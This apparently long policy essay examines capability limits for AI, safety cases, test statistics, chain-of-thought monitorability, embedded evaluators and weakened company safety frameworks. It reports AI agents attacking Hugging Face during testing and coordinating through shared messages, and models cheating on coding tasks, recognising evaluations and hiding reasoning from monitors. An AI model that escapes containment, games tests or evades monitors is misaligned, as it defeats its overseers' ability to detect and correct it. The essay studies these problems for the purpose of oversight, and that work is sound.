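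Manipulation is harder to deal with, because a company near a perplexity limit would want its model to look worse, whereas companies normally want good test scores. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity on any text containing that letter but may be extremely capable. Davidmanheim agrees that a company could sabotage its score on a particular text fairly easily, but thinks that most other measures would be easier to game.

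Another objection is that perplexity covers only pretraining. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, with much of the gain coming from reinforcement learning. According to Lorica, Anthropic fears that a limit on loss would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the wait to find better training methods, then advance suddenly once the limit was lifted.

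Ivanov estimated how much progress a cap on perplexity would miss, using 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal perplexity after pretraining, scores on Epoch AI's index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open models overall. About half of the progress (52%, plausible range 35% to 75%) therefore did not depend on better text prediction. If the same is true of closed frontier models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, such a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. That might still be worthwhile, and supporters of pacing could consider it about right.

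### What OpenAI proposed

The proposal of 30 November 2026, *People must remain in control of the future*, has two principles. The first is that there should be, in OpenAI's words, "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". These limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that developers should show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each capability threshold.

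The principle about thresholds resembles company frameworks and the lists in the previous section. The principle about limits relative to people is more unusual, because it would apply even to a system whose goals exactly matched its developers' goals. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes the reason: "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind, and says that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence.

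OpenAI favours perplexity as a measure of progress and calls it its "closest approximation of model IQ". In the earlier post, Pachocki suggested basing common limits on "perplexity and other measurements", not on perplexity alone. The comparison with IQ is somewhat misleading, because an IQ score places a person relative to other people and perplexity has no human reference point. To apply the principle about limits relative to people, somebody would have to work out how a given perplexity compares with human ability, probably by testing models with that score.

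The first threshold would concern monitorability. Developers rely heavily on reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts. Pachocki cites a successor to this method as an example of a milestone that would let developers go further. The need for one is already apparent, since according to Gizmodo, OpenAI's safety document for GPT-6 Astra reports a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor the model this way.

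*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes that OpenAI's proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies keep to it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. The education researcher Stephen Downes dismissed OpenAI's post as a fancy way of "saying there are no limits". That seems too harsh, since OpenAI presents the post as a starting point and did publish figures that help its competitors. But a company could endorse both principles today without changing any of its plans.

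### How much warning a threshold would give

OpenAI's loss record can be used to estimate roughly how soon a limit might take effect. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when log-perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. This range can stand in for the first limit, although Pachocki did not propose it as one. *OpenAI dévoile ses chiffres internes* (Aubard, 2026) gives approximate values from OpenAI's chart: 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for an unnamed model. Log-perplexity would have to fall another 0.06 to 0.08 from the unnamed model's value to reach the limit.

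How long that takes depends on the rate of progress, which seems to have changed abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two straight lines to the record of 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

| Assumed fall in log-perplexity | From 0.76 to 0.70 | From 0.76 to 0.68 |
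|---|---|---|
| 0.022 a year (2022 to early 2026) | 33 months | 44 months |
| 0.058 a year (average since GPT-3.5) | 12 months | 17 months |
| 0.156 a year (since February 2026) | 5 months | 6 months |

Someone who set this limit in January 2026, based on the trend to that date, would have expected to have years to prepare but might have had only months. Misreading the chart by 0.01 moves the shortest estimate by about three weeks. The actual warning time may be even shorter, because a company can be training a better model than the latest one it has disclosed.

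A less alarming explanation of the change, from gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform*, is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated research all at once. If so, the steep line shows OpenAI catching up, and progress should slow again. The average rate since GPT-3.5 would then be a better guide to future progress, and there would be a year or more of warning. gw does not claim to have proved this, and a few models over nine months are too little evidence to settle it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the data as further evidence that progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating.

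Five months is a short time to develop a new way to monitor AI systems. According to outside estimates that gw cites, the largest training runs take three to four months, so the shortest warning lasts little longer than one run. Developers who want more time would have to set the limit earlier, when they have less evidence of danger.

Perplexity would also have given almost no warning of capability gains over one long period. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although they came out almost three years apart and models learned to reason at length and work as agents in that time. In 2026, by contrast, perplexity improved much faster while broad capability indexes stayed on trend. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well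 they use additional output. If that is right, the gap between perplexity and the capability indexes may partly reflect how much output the tests allow.

Each measure has missed changes that the other detected, so a rule would be safer if it took effect when either one crossed its threshold. Even then, developers would not know which new capabilities to expect. Pachocki admits to not knowing which will appear at 0.70, and on some tasks models do no better than chance until their loss falls below a certain point. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that nobody on Earth predicted where each capability would fall on OpenAI's chart.

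### Where to put the gate

Which of these measures a developer can use depends on when the gate applies. Before training, there is no model to test, but the developer knows the planned computing power and can forecast the loss from much smaller runs, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. A gate at this point can prevent accidents during training and every later harm, including theft, because there are no weights to steal yet. However, because the decision depends on a forecast, it will sometimes hold back systems that would have been harmless.

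Developers could also put a gate between pretraining and reinforcement learning. By then they know the pretraining loss, but the model has not yet had much practice at pursuing goals with tools. A gate at this point comes too late to prevent the theft of a partly trained model, but early enough for developers to prepare containment and monitoring before they train the model as an agent.

Requiring a finished model to pass a test before internal use lets the developer check it before its own staff depend on it. OpenAI has had such a requirement since 2026. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, says that the company made its Astra model pass a mandatory alignment evaluation before broader internal deployment. This can keep a misaligned model away from the company's code and research, but the developer still has to run the model to test it. The campaign group Not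 For Private Gain (2026) counts over 17,000 actions in the weekend-long attack on Hugging Face, which AI agents carried out while OpenAI was testing them. A requirement that applies only after testing could not have prevented that attack, so rules for running the tests safely have to apply before testing begins.

A developer has more evidence about a model at release than at any earlier stage, including experience from its own use of the model. A release gate can still prevent misuse by customers. For a developer that publishes its weights, it is also the last chance to prevent harm, since nobody can recall the copies. A release gate doesn't prevent theft before release or stop a model from escaping control inside the company, and it never applies to a model that the company keeps for itself.

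The right gate therefore depends on the harm. For help with biological weapons, a release gate combined with strong security covers most of the danger, because the people likely to misuse the model are mostly outside the company. A release gate comes too late for loss of control, and for recursive self-improvement, which takes place inside the company. Since recursive self-improvement uses one model to build the next, a gate before a model's internal use also acts as a gate on training the next one.

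Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, would rather cap computing power than capabilities, because research continues to accumulate while a company waits at a capability limit. If computing power can't be capped, Stein-Perlman would still prefer a fixed delay before deployment to a capability limit. A fixed delay doesn't require anyone to measure how capable a model is, but it holds back a harmless model for as long as a dangerous one.

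## What would show that a requirement has been met

Once a requirement applies, somebody has to judge whether the developer meets it, and the third premise assumes that people can do this too.

### Who has to prove what

When test results are inconclusive, the decision depends on whether the developer or its critics have the burden of proof. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would give novices meaningful help with biological weapons. The companies added safeguards before releasing the models, even though nobody had proved the models dangerous.

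The usual argument for placing the burden on developers is that they know the most about their own models. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on international law, finds this reasoning in Judge Weeramantry's dissent at the International Court of Justice, when New Zealand tried to revive its case against French nuclear tests. Weeramantry argued that where damage may be irreversible, the party threatening it may hold most of the relevant information, so it makes sense to reverse the burden of proof. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) adds that because there are only a few frontier developers, the burden would fall on few companies and a regulator could review each one thoroughly. This argument will weaken if many more developers reach the frontier.

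The argument against a strict burden of proof is that it might hold back harmless systems indefinitely, because nobody can prove the complete absence of danger. Regulators in other industries avoid this by asking for proof that a risk is below a stated level. Miotti gives the example of the US nuclear regulator, which set the acceptable increase in cancer rates near a reactor at 0.1%. *Affirmative safety* (2024) proposes the same approach for AI, which would require somebody to set the acceptable level of risk.

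Bengio and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed. A tiered baseline can ease this by shifting the burden of proof as the stakes rise, from critics, who would have to show that a weak model is dangerous, to developers, who would have to show that a strong model is safe.

### A safety case for one claim

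When a developer bears the burden of proof, most proposals have it present its proof as a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to the British nuclear industry, which formally introduced it in 1965. A safety case has three parts: a claim about what is safe and in which setting, evidence such as test results, and an argument for why the evidence supports the claim.

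*Safety Cases* (2024), an early guide to justifying the safety of advanced AI, describes four types of argument. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause serious harm, that controls would stop it from doing so, that it is trustworthy enough not to try, or that a credible AI adviser has judged it safe. The first argument is the simplest, but it no longer holds once a model is capable of serious harm.

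Suppose that a developer wants to run a test of hacking skill like the one OpenAI was running in July 2026. It claims that the agents will not damage any computer outside the test. A short safety case for this claim might look like this:

| Step in the argument | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The test machines have no connection to the internet | Network settings, and a report by specialists who tried to get out | The specialists may have missed a route |
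| If an agent gets out anyway, a monitor alerts staff within ten minutes | The monitor caught all 300 escapes that staff staged | Real escapes may not resemble staged ones |
| The monitor is running throughout the test | An automatic log that a second team checks | The log may not cover every machine |
| Staff stop the test within five minutes of an alert | Timed drills, including some at night | Fifteen minutes may be enough to do damage |

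The step about the monitor's alerts is the most open to doubt, because staged escapes reflect what the staff can imagine, and OpenAI did not foresee what its agents did in July. OpenAI would have failed a different step, keeping the monitor running, which seems trivial by comparison. Writing out the argument makes such a step harder to overlook.

The chance that two safeguards both fail equals the product of their separate chances of failure only if the failures are independent. If there is a 5% chance that an agent gets out and a 5% chance that the monitor misses it, multiplying gives a 0.25% chance of an undetected escape. But an agent capable enough to get past one barrier is probably more likely than average to get past the other, which would make the real chance higher than 0.25%.

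A company can reach the right conclusion with a poor argument. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR considered the sample too small and the answer options too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative. The argument also overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up AI research considerably before automating all of it.

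METR accepted the conclusion mainly because of evidence that appeared after the model's release, such as METR's own tests. That evidence could not have informed a decision about whether to release the model. Anyone who writes a requirement therefore has to specify whether a developer can meet it just by being right or must also have shown before release that it was right.

Feakins and colleagues make the broader criticism that AI developers mostly write safety cases after training, to argue that tests have found nothing wrong. This risks what safety engineers call "paper safety", where the document merely confirms a decision that managers have already made. In other industries, engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and keep revising it until they retire the system. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead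 of arguing for a conclusion. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development.

British regulators also require a developer to make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means it can stop adding safety measures when they would cost grossly more than the improvement is worth. This works for a factory, but Feakins and colleagues note that if there is even a negligible chance of an existential catastrophe, the harm to be weighed appears infinite. No safety measure would then cost too much, so a developer following the rule could never stop adding them.

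### How little a clean test record proves

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case comes from tests, and statistics limits what tests can prove. Let p be the chance that a system fails in any one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

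The 3 comes from −ln(0.05), which is about 3.0. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the upper bound is 3/3,000, or one in a thousand. A system that fails once in a thousand trials still has a 5% chance of passing all 3,000. To show that a system fails no more than once in a million trials, a developer needs about 3 million trials without a failure, or about 4.7 million in total if one failure occurs. The 300 staged escapes in the example above show only that the monitor misses no more than about 1% of escapes of that kind.

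Whether a failure rate of one in a million is good enough depends on the harm and on how often people use the system. At that rate, a service that answers a billion requests a day would fail 1,000 times a day. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude replies, but not if they are usable instructions for a weapon.

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, examined this limit in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Aviation authorities usually accept no more than one failure that could destroy an airliner per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating this rate takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340 years on a thousand computers. Butler and Finelli also examined two possible shortcuts, and concluded that one of them, extrapolating from how quickly testers find and fix faults, still required far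 too much testing.

The other shortcut was to have separate teams write versions of the same program and use the majority output. This helps greatly if the versions fail independently, but in experiments, programs from different teams failed on the same inputs more often than expected by chance. Showing that versions fail independently at such low rates would again take an impossible amount of testing. AI developers face the same problem when they use one model to check another, especially if both were trained on similar data.

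Feakins and colleagues explain that people trust aircraft because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, not because test planes don't crash. Engineers test how bird strikes affect an engine, but that is one step among many. AI developers can't fully copy this approach, because a model's behaviour emerges from training and nobody designs it piece by piece.

AI developers can speed up testing by running many copies of a model at once. If each trial takes one minute, a thousand copies can complete 3 million trials in about two days. But if each trial takes an agent a whole day, the same number of copies would need more than eight years. Testing can therefore establish fairly low failure rates for short answers, but not for long agent tasks, which matter most for loss of control.

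### Why more trials may not help

The formula assumes that trials are independent, which is rarely true of AI tests. Suppose a tester writes 30 scenarios and uses a program to produce 100 variations of each. If a model that passes one variation of a scenario passes all of them, the 3,000 trials provide about as much information as 30, and the upper bound on the failure rate is about 10% instead of 0.1%. Trials also aren't independent when agents can communicate. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents joined the same scheme after finding each other's messages, so counting each agent as a separate trial would have greatly overstated the amount of evidence.

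People also use models differently from how testers do. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between test formats. It also warns that testing a model on its own is not enough to predict how it will behave inside the software that lets it work as an agent. Some of this software had little effect on safety, but some reduced it by amounts that varied widely among the six models tested.

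Developers can check whether a model meets a requirement by basing the test on real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes taking conversations that people had with earlier models, removing identifying details and having the new model write the next reply. Users have already supplied the situations, so testers don't have to imagine every possible failure. The method is hardest to apply to agents with tools, since testers may have to recreate files and websites as they were at the time of the original conversation.

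Models can also recognise some tests, which makes it harder to show that a requirement has been met. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites research that looked inside a model for signs of this recognition. These signs appeared in about 26% of problems from a well-known coding test and 16% of cases in a test of destructive behaviour, but in under 1% of real conversations. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model changes its behaviour. More trials can't show whether it does, because they only reduce uncertainty about how the model behaves in tests. *The Evaluation Differential* recommends that developers make only safety claims that would still hold if a model behaved differently in real use.

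The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) provides more encouraging evidence. The UK's AI Security Institute asked models to distinguish records of its simulated tests from records of its staff's actual coding work, and all of them did little better than chance. The tests closely imitated real use, which may explain why these results were better than the others. However, the institute only tested whether models would sabotage safety research, and it says models' awareness of tests still complicates its results.

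### Monitorability as a worked case

OpenAI wants the first shared threshold to concern monitorability. A direct way to measure monitorability is to stage misbehaviour and count how often a monitor notices it. METR (2026) summarised experiments of this kind in a February progress report. One model reviewed the actions of an agent working on a software task and judged whether the agent was also pursuing a different task. The monitor's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. METR also measured how much reading the agent's reasoning helped the monitor.

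*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) examines a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. A monitor caught 60% of the cheating when it saw only the model's actions and 95% when it also read the model's reasoning.

*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) seems to support the opposite conclusion. The researchers added hints about the answer to questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%.

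The two studies measure different things. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes monitorability from faithfulness, which is whether the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning. For monitoring to work, the text has to reveal a harmful plan whenever the model needs to reason to carry it out. A model can use a hint with hardly any reasoning, but cheating on a complicated task usually takes some planning. The low figures for hints therefore show that a clean record of reasoning cannot prove that nothing else influenced the model, but they don't show that a monitor would miss a complex attack.

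*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes two measures that don't require staged misbehaviour. Legibility is whether a person can follow the reasoning, and coverage is whether the text includes all the reasoning the model needed for its answer. These measures are meant as an early warning that monitoring is getting harder, so a good score would not show that a monitor catches misbehaviour.

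A monitor's performance depends on how often it raises false alarms as well as on the share of misbehaviour it catches. Suppose a monitor catches 95% of bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones, and one run in 10,000 is bad. In a million runs, it would catch 95 of the 100 bad ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms, so staff would have to examine roughly 105 harmless runs for every bad one they found. A company could improve its detection rate simply by flagging more runs, even if staff then had no time to read the alerts.

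A passing mark for a monitor would have to include both a detection rate and a false alarm rate. For example, the monitor might have to catch at least 99% of staged sabotage while flagging no more than one ordinary run in a thousand. To show with 95% confidence that it meets the 99% rate, a developer would need about 300 staged cases if it misses none, or about 470 if it misses one.

The requirement would also have to specify which monitor to use, what it can read and who chooses the staged cases. If developers choose the cases, they may pick the kinds of misbehaviour that their monitors already catch. Because detection depends on how strong the monitor is relative to the agent, a pass should expire when the developer trains a stronger agent. The 2025 figures come from models now far from the frontier, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

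Training makes the score harder to interpret. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) treats monitorability as something developers can train for directly. That would help a baseline, because developers who fail the requirement could work towards meeting it. But a model trained on a particular measure may improve more on that measure than it does in general, so evaluators would need to keep some of their cases and methods out of training.

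### Who checks

Most of this evidence comes from inside companies, so outsiders need a way to examine it. Amodei proposed in September 2026 that every frontier developer accept embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with access like an employee's. They would check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both how it trains models and the finished products. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals, and in November Amodei included embedded evaluators in his principles for legislation. Companies that signed the White House Accord have also promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and Illinois law will require audits.

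Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), dated 15 October, announced that a METR team had started work. The company is also working with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues. It cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove certain narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of how Anthropic's models are built. METR can say publicly whether it considers a redaction justified.

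On 5 November METR published its first large study based on this kind of access. The work began in August, before the formal announcement. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for over eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

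Readers cannot check much of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, with the stated aim of removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. This concern is reasonable, but it makes a shared baseline harder to verify. Developers who agree to wait will want proof that their rivals are waiting too, and the most convincing proof may also help them catch up.

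A government body could see the full evidence without passing it on to competitors. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the report at all, but suggests that Congress demand the complete version.

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison is only partly apt, because bank examiners work for the government and have the legal power to demand records and order a bank to change its practices. A bank also can't remove examiners whose findings it dislikes. Supervisors with these powers can still act too late. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the US Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had identified weaknesses but had not made the bank fix them quickly enough.

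Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with close personal ties to a client would normally have to withdraw from an audit.

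METR has some protection against financial pressure. It says that it is funded mainly by donations, has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot take donations from employees of frontier developers, although it uses large amounts of free access to their models. But it also depends on the companies' cooperation. METR admits in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good working relationships influenced how it designed the process and how hard it pushed back against redactions. It sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for disclosing these pressures, but few people would be satisfied if a bank examiner said the same.

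Gyges's argument about independence seems to have weakened since November, because METR has used its access to disagree with Anthropic publicly. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The objection about authority still stands, because METR cannot make Anthropic apply the stricter requirements.

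Embedded evaluators also rely on employees who are willing to talk to them. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Korbak reported being told that the reason was the way Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face incident, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and the researchers' letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material.

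OpenAI denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or speaking out. It has not said publicly what the researchers disclosed, so outsiders can't tell whether they broke a reasonable rule or the company punished them for being frank. Either way, the effect on other staff may be similar. The three researchers fear that the way OpenAI communicated about their dismissals has discouraged open disagreement about safety, and an employee who doesn't know what they may disclose has good reason to tell an evaluator as little as possible. A baseline that relies on embedded evaluators would therefore need to state in advance what employees may tell them, and to give someone other than the employer the final say in disputes.

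## Companies' own staged commitments and how they have held

The first part of the fourth premise is that companies will not reliably wait alone. The most direct evidence on this claim is the companies' own record. Since 2023, several have promised to wait under certain conditions, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training or releases although no agreement required them to.

### If-then commitments

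An if-then commitment is a promise of the form "if a model can do X, then safeguard Y must be in place". For example, a developer might promise that if a model can guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the company will not release it until its filters withstand a determined attempt to get past them. Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk, described the approach in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. This approach lets people agree on a response without agreeing on when, or whether, the danger will arrive. Signing gives a developer who expects the capability next year a plan for handling it. Even a developer who thinks it is decades away gives up nothing by signing because, as with tiered requirements, the commitment restricts them only when a model reaches the specified capability.

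Anthropic had already built its first Responsible Scaling Policy around such promises in September 2023. The policy borrowed from biosafety levels, which require laboratories to use stricter containment for more dangerous microbes. Each "AI Safety Level" set the safeguards needed for models of a given degree of danger. Models at the time were at level 2. Level 3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, and Anthropic left the details of higher levels for later. If a model was about to reach a level and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) quotes the company as still promising in May 2025 "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection.

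The same staged approach has since appeared in China. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published in July 2025 for developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines", which call for extra protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on further development or release.

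Anthropic carried out part of its plan in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 and applied the level 3 safeguards for the first time. The company's own assessment the following February was mixed, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critical commentary. Anthropic credited the policy with somewhat stronger safeguards and with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write their own frameworks. But it also said that the policy had not produced agreement about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and that governments had moved slowly. The commentary's own complaint is that some requirements changed when they became inconvenient.

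### What version 3 dropped

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, without the promise to pause. It opens with safety recommendations for the whole industry, separate from the company's own commitments. Many of the conditions Anthropic had set for its own progress became standards it thinks every developer should meet. The commitments it still makes alone are largely about planning and disclosure, including a safety roadmap and regular risk reports with provisions for outside review.

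Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the decision to TIME, saying that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that making commitments alone did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reports. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no single AI company could slow down unless regulators stepped in.

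The argument for this is reasonable. If the most careful of several closely matched developers stops, the others may reach the same capability a few months later with weaker safeguards. The danger would then arise anyway, and the careful developer would have lost its influence over how the industry handles it. Anthropic had also always reserved the right to revise the policy, including if other developers made no similar promises, so strictly speaking it withdrew its promise rather than breaking it.

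Critics reply that Anthropic has basically given up on hard barriers to releasing a model and will go ahead whenever it finds its own arguments reasonable. Kaplan may well be right that a lone pause would achieve little, but in saying so he concedes the critics' point about the promise. Competition was foreseeable in 2023. A promise to stop is only useful if it holds when stopping would put the company at a disadvantage, and Anthropic withdrew its promise because of that disadvantage.

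Version 3 comes close to replacing Anthropic's promise with an offer to hold to the stricter standard if everyone else does. Premise 4 predicts that companies will say this. Such an offer is weak evidence that a company would keep to a shared rule, because the company gives up nothing by making it.

### How promises change between versions

Anthropic's rewrite drew attention because the company dropped such a prominent promise. To find out how typical it was, Zhu (2026), a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' safety frameworks for *Silent Revision* and compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from seven companies. Zhu broke each framework into individual commitments, meaning any statement that binds the company to a practice, however loosely. Zhu then recorded whether the next version kept, strengthened, weakened or removed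 each commitment, or moved it to another document, and whether it added new ones. A change counted as material only if it altered the commitment's scope or threshold, who had to act, how firm the duty was, what the company would disclose or what would follow from a result.

Of the 710 commitments in the study, 173 were new. Among the rest, Zhu found 306 material changes, and 230 of these (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it out of the framework. The 75% excludes new and unchanged commitments. Zhu's totals imply that about 43% of existing commitments became weaker or left the framework at a revision, 14% became stronger and 43% did not materially change. If every addition counts as an improvement, these 230 changes make up just under half of all changes. Counting every addition this way is probably too generous, because a new duty to publish a report doesn't make up for the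 loss of a duty to stop.

Some of the changes removed details that let outsiders check a promise. Google DeepMind had a threshold for models that speed up AI research, and gave the example of doubling the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access. Its next version kept only third-party testing at OpenAI's discretion, and OpenAI did not include this change among the twelve items in its list of changes.

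Zhu also measured how openly companies reported their changes, using a strict and a lenient count. The lenient count treats a change as announced if readers can tell roughly where to look for it, while the strict count requires the announcement to show what changed and in which direction. For example, if a company drops a duty to consult outside experts but says only that it changed its "procedural commitments", the change is announced on the lenient count but not on the strict one. Companies had published some account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs, which contained 392 material changes. They failed to announce 252 of these (64%) on the strict count and 118 (30%) on the lenient one. The table gives the figures for each revision.

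| Revision | Weaker, removed or moved | Stronger | New | Unannounced, strict count | Unannounced, lenient count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% | 11% |
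| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver 2024 to 2.0 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% | 25% |
| xAI, four revisions | 43 | 23 | 22 | No account | No account |

Companies failed to announce 70% of weakenings on the strict count, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings, since the people who write these announcements may be keener to describe what is new. Anthropic explained at length why it had dropped its pause promise but did not mention, for example, that it had also dropped a commitment to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for its three smaller revisions between April and May 2026, but not for version 3.0.

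The figures for announcements are less certain than those for direction. One of Anthropic's Claude models coded the entries first. Zhu then reviewed about a third of them individually, accepted the rest after a spot check, and later re-examined every entry on which repeat runs disagreed. Two other Claude models independently coded a sample of fifty entries. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement with Zhu was above 0.9 on whether a commitment had changed and in which direction. On whether the company had announced the change, it was only about 0.6 for the entries where there was a real choice to make, which is below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. Most of these disagreements were about partly announced changes, so they affect the 64% figure more than the 30%. Zhu was the only person who coded the material, and models from one family may make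 the same mistakes. But Zhu's corrections mostly moved changes from "silent" to "partly announced", which weakened the paper's main finding.

### What companies promise and what they do

A framework that started out strict can lose commitments and still be strong, but Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a risk management organisation, suggest that most were not strict to begin with. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, giving 0% for a practice that a company does not mention and 100% for an exemplary one. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. SaferAI deliberately chose a demanding standard, and a young industry could hardly be expected to match nuclear power. However, a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median,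 so companies could promise much more without inventing new practices.

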